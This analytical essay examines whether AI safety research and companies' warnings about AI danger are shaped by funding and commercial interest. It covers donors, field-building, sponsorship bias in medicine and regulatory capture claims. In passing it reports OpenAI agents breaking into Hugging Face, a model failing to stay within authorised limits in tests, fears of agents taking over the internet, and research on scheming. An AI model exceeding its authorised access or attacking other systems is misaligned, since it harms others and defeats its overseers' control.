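Training reaches people earlier, when they may not have firm opinions. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen roughly 20-fold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Transformer reports that MATS and much of the other training in alignment get their money from a small, close-knit group of donors with ties to EA. A student might arrive undecided, spend months with a mentor who expects a catastrophe, and leave agreeing. That could be because the mentor's arguments were good, or because the student found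 it awkward to disagree with someone who would later write a reference.

MATS has so many applicants that it must reject many who are almost as good as those it accepts. Comparing how the two groups' opinions change over several years would give a fair estimate of the programme's effect on its students' beliefs, but even a large effect would not show whether the students had learned something or merely conformed.

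Some insiders have criticised how the field recruits. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, describes newcomers who hope to double their impact by recruiting "two other people like me". It argues that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research. Recruiting people like oneself also tends to bring in people with the same opinions.

Funders can also influence which questions researchers study. One possible example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal components how it produces its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, included "Funders need grant recipients"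 among their joking explanations for why academics had taken up the field.

If money explains researchers' enthusiasm for interpretability, those who win grants for it should then move into the field more often than similar researchers whose applications failed. This difference would not show that the money was badly spent, because funders are supposed to direct researchers to questions the funders think are important.

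Cost can affect research even when a funder has no preferred answer. In Bo and colleagues' survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers, lack of funding ranked second, after lack of time, among obstacles to research with human participants. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to abandon a neuroscience study estimated to cost $300,000. Another estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 a paper. Researchers who are short of money will therefore tend to study models more than the people who use them.

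Supervisors also influence what researchers study and how they present it. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about working on social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research, because the student's adviser wanted better benchmark scores. About 71% of the survey's respondents worked in universities, so it provides less evidence about non-profits that depend on a few donors.

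A field can lose its sceptics without anyone dismissing them, because a researcher who concludes that AI poses little danger has less reason to stay, and a donor who wants to reduce the danger has less reason to fund her. Some people in effective altruism (EA) have argued for more care about whom they let in. In *casebash's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, casebash discusses three people who had left an AI forecasting organisation to do work that casebash thought would speed up AI. casebash argues that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire, and predicts that the three people's former employer will find it harder to raise money.

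casebash is complaining about people who use what they learned to profit from the AI boom, not asking employers to exclude sceptics. But an employer who feared losing a grant over a former employee's next job might well prefer a candidate who seemed more worried about AI. Following people's careers after they leave the field would show whether those who had come to doubt the danger were more likely to leave.

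Funders have sometimes paid sceptics. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest with $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its thinking about AI risk, and several winners argued that the danger was smaller than many safety researchers believed. Such a prize is useful evidence that a funder will listen to these arguments, but it doesn't provide the continuing income a researcher needs for a career.

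Safety researchers who work for AI companies instead face pressure to play down risks. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. He said this discouraged people from taking on projects they might not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous, but if they are accurate, dependence on a company has made some safety researchers sound less alarmed than they are.

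### Studies of AI safety researchers

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the fullest critical account of how the field sustains itself in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analyse its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions, and argue that its recruitment and research support each other.

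They illustrate this with an imagined student who cares about the ethics of technology. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns about machines far more intelligent than people, and follows online debates about how to do the most good. Later she takes a job building language models and reads papers from the same forums in her spare time. One community has informed many of the major decisions in her life, though nobody has deceived or bribed her.

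Ahmed and colleagues also credit the FTX Future Fund's 2022 grants with expanding this community and its influence. The community stayed active after the fund collapsed. This is some evidence that its members' beliefs did not depend on that money, although other donors were still paying many of them.

The study can identify ways in which people might come to agree, but it doesn't measure how much each one changed people's minds. It also deliberately excludes other communities, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than climate science or AI ethics. AI ethics researchers also have conferences, mentors and sympathetic foundations. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that had its own strong point of view. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast about the special issue, quotes the issue's complaint that the wealth and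 ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category.

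The two fields may be less separate than this figure suggests. About 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both lists, which does not fit well with two closed camps. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Their test of distance is more convincing evidence of separation, as only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in the randomly labelled network.

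None of these figures measures the effect of money. Roytburg and Miller say separate funding streams help sustain the divide, but they collected no data on funding, and different methods or university departments could also keep researchers apart. Their sample leaves out preprints and forum posts, where some of the non-profits that depend most on donors publish much of their work. Many papers name their funders, so a follow-up study could test whether researchers with the same funder are more likely to work together or reach the same conclusions.

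Weak outside checking would make any influence from funders harder to detect. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some substance. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing independent checks could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie was the only coder. Navaie notes that independent replication is also uncommon in mainstream AI research, so safety donors are unlikely to be the main reason for its absence.

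Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for the field. Researchers would disclose their funding, report failed experiments, commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim, and reward people who find flaws. The last two measures would give sceptics paid work. The code could help readers catch a distorted result, but it would not reveal studies that nobody ran because nobody would fund them. Following it would also take time and money, and Navaie recognises that a group adopting it alone could be at a disadvantage.

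Some of the bias in the field may have nothing to do with funding. In a 2025 paper quoted by Transformer, researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the failed attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They think most safety researchers are sincerely concerned, and that this concern may lead them to read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

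### The comparison with medicine

Medicine has much better evidence on how funding affects research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Most of its results are risk ratios, where 1 means that an outcome was equally common in both groups.

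| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

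A ratio of 1.27 means, for example, that if 60 of every 100 independent studies found a treatment effective, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. The Cochrane reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The interval for harms is so wide that the ratio could be above or below 1.

Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who is receiving the treatment. So the bias must have come in some other way. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, argues that drug companies usually control the research they pay for. A company can choose a weak rival treatment for comparison, hire ghostwriters for the articles, and leave disappointing trials unpublished. About 70% to 75%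 of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms, not to independent scientists. Part of the difference might also have an innocent explanation, if companies mainly fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

Later figures fit this argument. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Trials with at least one industry author were also more likely to favour the sponsor than those with none.

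If most of the bias comes from the funder's control over the research, the medical figures probably overstate how much a philanthropic grant biases results. A foundation that funds a safety laboratory usually lets it design its own experiments and write them up. Safety research inside an AI company is more like a drug trial, since the company employs the researchers, owns the model and can decide what they publish.

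Donors also have less money at stake in any one result than drug companies do. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* explains that a trial showing that a drug is less effective or less safe than its rivals can be a considerable financial risk for the company that sells it. A philanthropist loses no sales when a researcher finds that an AI model is harmless. Such a finding might embarrass a donor who has warned about AI for years, but a donor who owns shares in the company that developed the model might profit from it.

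A safety donor's preferred results are also less clear than those of a drug company, which wants its drug to work. A donor who paid for tests of dangerous abilities might see an alarming result as proof that the tests were needed, while a donor who paid for a new method of controlling AI would be pleased to hear that it worked. Bias could therefore make findings from the tests too frightening and findings about the control method too reassuring.

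In one respect, though, philanthropy could distort AI safety more than sponsorship distorts medicine. Rival drug companies favour different products, and public agencies fund trials that can be compared with the companies' own. AI safety has a few large donors with similar ideas about the danger, so their biases are less likely to cancel out. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, so there are fewer independently funded studies for comparison. The analogy is also weaker because much AI safety research is closer to basic science than to drug trials, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how industry funding affects basic science.

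Researchers could do a similar study of AI safety. They could ask readers to rate several hundred papers by how alarming the findings are, without telling the readers who funded each paper, and then compare the ratings by funder. They would need to compare papers on the same question, because a donor who pays for tests of dangerous abilities will get more reports of dangerous abilities even if every test is fair.

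### Rivalry for grants and criticism of funders

Safety groups often need money from the same donors. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to groups and researchers working on advanced AI, according to Transformer. There is little public evidence of how groups compete for particular grants, because funders rarely publish the applications they reject.

Hendrycks's criticism of interpretability shows that it can be hard to tell rivalry from honest disagreement. His Center for AI Safety works on other approaches and has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's money. If grantmakers lost interest in interpretability, they would have more to spend on groups like his. But he was criticising the judgement of people whose support his field needs, which is an unlikely way to win their favour. Whether interpretability deserves the money depends on what its researchers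 have found, not on Hendrycks's interests.

Competition could make safety groups either more careful or more alarmist. A group might look for mistakes in a rival's research, which would help everyone, or it might make its own warnings more dramatic to stand out. If donors rewarded dramatic warnings, groups that gave higher estimates of the danger would win more money than groups doing similar work with lower estimates. Comparing successful and failed funding applications would test this directly.

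Some groups have criticised their funders. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published an article on insularity arguing that a tight social circle of funders and researchers may mistake groupthink for truth. The article names Coefficient and mentions Paul Christiano's marriage to one of Coefficient's senior AI advisers. This is good evidence that a publication can embarrass its main funder, but weaker evidence about what happens to groups that reject the funder's basic beliefs, because the article accepts that AI could be very dangerous and calls for the field to study the danger better.

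Groups have also taken positions that could cost their donors money. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating even though SaferAI's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, had invested in the company. The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 would also have applied to Anthropic. Tallinn signed the institute's letter, so the institute wasn't defying him, but the case suggests that a donor's investments don't necessarily determine what groups connected to him ask for. Neither group, however, told its donors that the danger from AI was too small to deserve their money.

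## Do AI companies warn of danger to sell products or shut out rivals?

Critics accuse frontier AI developers of warning about danger to advertise their models, to distract legislators from present harms, or to shape regulation in their own favour. Developers would behave differently depending on which of these motives they had.

| Mechanism | What a company using it should do | What would count against it |
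|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Warn most when it needs customers or investors, and stress the power of its own models | Investors or customers treat the warnings as bad news |
| Distraction | Warn when laws on present harms are close to passing, and resist those laws | It accepts liability for present harms, or its warnings bring it extra duties |
| Capture | Push for rules with high fixed costs, and oppose exemptions for small firms | It backs rules that only the largest firms must follow, or fights regulation altogether |

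### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the capture theory its best-known form in 1983. He used the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could please both while giving only the Baptists' reasons in public.

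The Baptists could be right about drink even if the model is correct. But the model is a reason to look closely at the details of a rule, because that is where a profiteer's interest shows. A bootlegger wants the law to stop legal sales but not drinking.

Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), a partisan newsletter article, describes an older case. Chicago's big meatpackers had backed federal inspection since 1891 because it got their meat back into European markets. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, they fought mainly to keep the Treasury paying the inspectors, and they won. Dirty meat was a real danger, and the large packers still gained an advantage over the small ones.

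In his 2023 essay, Andreessen cast AI executives as the bootleggers, who would profit if the government protected a few approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source software. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes his later description of meetings in which Biden administration officials told him that AI would be a matter of "two or three big companies". His account, if accurate, shows what some officials wanted, but not that the companies had asked for it.

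Two well-known computer scientists made similar charges in October 2023. Andrew Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Both men had interests of their own, since Ng invests in AI start-ups and LeCun then worked for Meta, which released its models for free.

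David Sacks, who has also accused the non-profits, repeated the charge against AI companies in September 2026. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel".

### Does danger sell?

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* relies on the timing of a funding round. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on AI's dangers. The magazine calls the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning. If AI is the most consequential technology in history, that is a reason for investors to buy as well as for citizens to worry.

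Amodei's essay came out on 26 January 2026, by the date in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Investors were already interested in early December, when The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was raising a private round that could value it above $300 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) put the valuation at about $350 billion after investments by Microsoft and Nvidia, up from $183 billion in September. Anthropic's value had nearly doubled in the months before the essay, and it rose by less than 9% between the essay and the February round.

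Anthropic also had financial news so often that an essay could easily come shortly before some of it by chance. From September 2025 to November 2026 there were at least seven such events: three investment rounds, reports in May 2026 of a fourth, a confidential filing for a share sale, a public prospectus and the listing. An essay published on a random day in that period had roughly a one in four chance of appearing within the 17 days before one of them.

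The New Republic doesn't offer the kinds of evidence that would suggest a causal link between the essay and the funding round, such as investors raising their bids after reading the essay or executives' emails about timing it to the round. It also doesn't compare many funding rounds to see whether those that followed a warning raised more than the company's revenue would predict.

Later changes in Anthropic's valuation don't suggest that warnings excite investors. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought in early October that the company might be worth $2 trillion. They lowered this to about $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and lowered it again after technology shares fell on 5 November. They seem to have been responding to the company's finances and the market. Anthropic did warn in its prospectus that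 AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but it listed this among the risks to investors, where companies disclose things that might lower their share price.

On 30 November, when Amodei published another call for caution, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7%. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is hostile to the company, concedes that this is hard to interpret. The index provider MSCI added the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

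Other executives' statements also fit poorly with the theory that AI companies warn of danger to advertise their products. Microsoft and Nvidia would have had strong reason to spread fear of extinction if it sold AI, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving soon, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he had never worried about the technology. Jeff Bezos had already called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of a takeover more hysterical than valid. By the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company who had plainly said that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

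Even the executives who had warned of the danger said less about it as their companies grew. Sam Altman, who had written about it before OpenAI existed, said in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. A month later, Amodei published a long essay about how good the future could be. Investors and regulators seem to have given both men reasons to sound optimistic.

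A narrower version of the theory could still be true. A start-up with no product may need a frightening story to attract staff and money, while an established company may not. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that the founders of both companies presented themselves as uniquely trustworthy developers of a dangerous technology, before market incentives took over. But this version doesn't easily explain why the warnings grew louder again in 2026, when both companies had billions in revenue. The break-in at Hugging Face is a simpler explanation, although both companies were also preparing to sell shares.

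If companies regarded alarm as good marketing, we might expect them to let their staff spread it. Zvi points out that current employees of AI companies are less willing than former ones to talk publicly about extinction, mostly because of cultural pressure but sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. This counts against the theory but isn't decisive, because many companies want publicity and still prefer their executives to control it.

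In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a commercial benefit from Anthropic's reputation for safety. He writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. A company known for caution gains when the public thinks AI is dangerous, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, even if the danger itself doesn't attract customers.

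### Present harms and liability

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch makes the fullest recent case that AI companies warn of extinction to distract from other harms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he compares AI executives with the heads of American tobacco companies, who met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives changed the subject instead. In 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In his account, talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made.

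He thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it than plotted this together. His main evidence is the order of events. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May, then praised America's voluntary rules for AI. Later she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

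Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kayser-Bril accuses executives of duplicity because none of those who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it. Musk deserves this criticism, since he signed the letter and launched his own AI company the same year, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed it. The Commission's main proposal to loosen the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, which is a long delay if the proposal resulted from a distraction.

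If companies warned of catastrophe to escape the EU's AI Act, they still ended up with more duties, which were also added during the months when those warnings were prominent. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The final law requires their developers to test them and report serious incidents, and it kept rules on AI in hiring and other sensitive uses.

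There is better evidence that companies resisted the EU's AI Act through ordinary lobbying. In June 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften the Act while its CEO, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk. This was self-interested and arguably two-faced, but the argument didn't rely on warnings of danger.

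Liability is a useful test because a company that wanted to avoid paying for present harms would try to limit it. Townhall objects that Amodei asked for audits in his September essay but didn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more because it grows with the harm a product does. His November proposals partly answer this objection. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wrote that regulation should not exempt companies from civil liability. But this would only keep the liability that already exists, and would not make it easier for someone rejected by a biased hiring program to sue the company that made it.

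### Who backed the safety bills

Altman gave supporters of the capture theory some of their best evidence in May 2023, when he asked US senators for an agency to license the most capable models. Licensing is a well-known way to keep out competitors. But in 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

The first serious American bill on catastrophic AI risk was California's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans and undergo audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The capture theory predicts that the biggest companies would welcome such a bill, but most of them fought it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered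 only the largest models and he thought smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025. It requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of its own. Illinois's SB 315 also has a $500 million threshold, and New York brought its RAISE Act closer to SB 53 in 2026.

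These thresholds answer the most common form of the capture charge. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* argues that mandatory audits would crush a hypothetical team of seven engineers in Miami or Austin, but a $500 million revenue threshold would exempt that team. Similarly, Townhall says that Anthropic would pass an approval process based on model size and start-ups would not, but a start-up with a small model wouldn't have to apply.

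Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so the contract costs it about a quarter of 1% of revenue. The same contract would cost a developer just above the line, with revenue of $500 million, 40% of that revenue. No law requires a contract of that size, and a smaller developer could presumably manage with fewer evaluators. But if Anthropic's practice became the legal standard, it would favour the richest companies, whatever Amodei intended.

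Estimates of the average cost are much lower. Scott Alexander has argued that safety regulation would add at most 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, as paraphrased in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. But an average can hide differences between companies, and the capture theory is about which companies pay more than their share.

Open models may be the critics' strongest case. Many small firms build products on models that anyone can download, such as Meta's. A revenue threshold would exempt these firms from audits, but it wouldn't help them if a regulator stopped Meta from releasing its next model. Developers can't recall a model once people have copied it, so regulators could reasonably demand more proof of safety before an open release. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose a cheap competitor as a result. To show that this was the purpose, critics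 would have to find the companies asking for stricter treatment of open models than the danger could justify.

The industry's political spending doesn't suggest a single plan. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants one national framework in place of state AI laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

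Brockman funded opposition to strict rules, which counts against the claim that such rules were a plot by the leading companies. But large companies can also profit from a weak national law that cancels stronger state ones, so Leading the Future's donors could also be suspected of self-interest. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. One would expect a donation like Anthropic's both from a company trying to capture regulation and from one that believes its own warnings.

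OpenAI's public position shifted again in September 2026, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone News. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and new rules looked much more likely. A company that expects a law anyway has good reason to support a version it can accept, so a late endorsement is weak evidence of its beliefs.

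### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei gave the critics much more to object to on 12 September 2026, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was that a group of agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe by behaving the same way. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

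He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, the democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier".

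Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people saw the plan as a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale, while others thought it was far too weak for the danger. Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" that would shut China out.

The cartel charge has some merit. A cartel is an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce, and Amodei did ask competitors to slow down together. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. The leading company gains the most from a joint slowdown because its rivals have less chance to catch up.

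An agreement could also save the companies money. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the suspicion that executives want to slow the enormous capital spending that has locked them into a race nobody can win. If so, Anthropic's spending should have levelled off, but the company spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, and another $5 billion in the third quarter. These bills reflect earlier commitments, so spending in 2027 will be a better test.

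The companies have not behaved like a cartel in the market. The Paypers reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible, whereas members of a cartel usually try to keep prices up. Amodei also asked for the government to mediate, and wanted outsiders in the building who could report what they saw. Secret conspirators would be unlikely to ask for legal permission in public, although Townhall takes the request as a sign of guilt, because Amodei knew that talks between rivals might otherwise break the law.

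### The share sale

The essay appeared as Anthropic was preparing its listing. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* calls Amodei's position a commercially useful doomerism that could help promote the sale, but grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere. *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry called the warnings "hype and puffery".

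At the time, the essay looked at least as likely to hurt the share sale as to help it. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that Anthropic would have to amend its paperwork and that its bankers might lower the price or postpone the listing. A promoter who only wanted to sell shares could have waited ten weeks to publish. But buyers would surely have asked about the Hugging Face incident anyway, and a chief executive who had already addressed the problem publicly might have reassured them.

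WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at $83 each. That was only a little over 1% of their holdings, so they still stand to gain or lose from later changes in the share price, including those caused by any law that Amodei persuades Congress to pass.

Amodei's November essay followed the listing by 11 days. He proposed a law for frontier developers only, with mandatory tests and regulators who could block a dangerous model. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. This would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals. Whether it would hurt Anthropic more depends on how far ahead Anthropic is and how much of its lead comes from using its own models, and outsiders can't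 easily measure either.

### What the companies gave up

A company that only pretended to be worried would probably avoid expensive precautions, but both leading companies took some in 2026. OpenAI paused training of some of its models in August and again in September, then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

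These decisions are strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI uses danger as advertising, because a company can't sell subscriptions to a model it doesn't release. They are weaker evidence about whether its executives expect AI to cause a catastrophe. A company can hold back a defective product just to protect itself, and OpenAI had just had to explain how its agents came to attack another company. Releasing a model that ignored its limits might have hurt OpenAI far more than waiting.

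Altman gave up even less by deciding not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026. He told Fortune that the concerns about safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public", but OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until the following year.

Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities. The company also imposed a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following.

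Anthropic's recent growth gives a rough idea of what the delay might cost. Its annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October. If the delay set that growth back by six weeks, annualised revenue would be about $14 billion lower than it would otherwise have been, or roughly $1.2 billion a month. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic is still selling its existing models and has continued its smaller experiments.

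Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because outsiders never saw the original schedule. It also found that Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less impressive as a new sacrifice but more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more ten days before the listing.

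Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. Amodei says that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. Anthropic also lost government business. *AI and Its Discontents* (Dispatches, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration barred it from federal contracts in February 2026, after it refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for certain autonomous weapons. Picking a fight with the government is a poor way to gain influence over it. But the dispute was over how officials could use AI, so it is only indirect evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe about the risk of extinction.

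Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does are unimpressed with Anthropic's record. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice. He also doubts the company's central argument, that staying ahead lets it move its rivals towards better practices. Staying ahead also pushes those rivals to develop AI faster.

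### Would the plot make sense?

In October 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that warning of extinction would be an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot. To use regulation to keep out small rivals, a company needs the public to think that AI is too dangerous for amateurs but safe in the hands of a large firm. People who believe warnings about extinction may instead decide that nobody should build the technology, least of all a company whose own chief executive says it could get out of control.

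Public opinion did move towards restricting AI. Zvi quotes a national poll from the autumn in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. By then, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have suggested nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors turn against the companies. A company looking for a protected market would not want any of these measures.

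The argument is weaker against the claim that warnings are advertising, because advertising can influence investors for a few months before the public reacts. It also assumes that executives judge the consequences well. They might have expected to frighten people just enough and then found that they couldn't control the result. And an executive who sincerely fears AI could still prefer the version of a law that suits his company, which would make him both the moral campaigner and the profiteer that Yandle's model separates.

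## What evidence separates a sincere warning from a self-interested one?

An executive who profits from warning about AI can still fear it, so a financial interest doesn't settle whether he is sincere. It can help to ask whether he held the belief before he could profit from it, whether people without his incentive share it, what he gave up to speak, and whether his statements changed when his interests did.

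The likely answers depend on whether the advocate has weighed the evidence fairly, is lying, or is engaged in motivated reasoning.

| Question | Careful and sincere | Deceitful | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the belief come before the reward? | Often, though later evidence may have persuaded some | Rarely, unless the deceiver planned years ahead | Sometimes, because standing among friends can come before money |
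| Do people without the incentive agree? | Many who know the same evidence do | Only those whom the deception has fooled | Some do, but they tend to give lower estimates |
| Do advocates pay a price for speaking? | Some accept a large loss | Only if they expect a larger gain | Some accept a large loss, because they believe the warning |
| Do statements change when interests change? | Only if the evidence changes too | Quickly, towards the new interest | Gradually, for reasons the speaker finds convincing |

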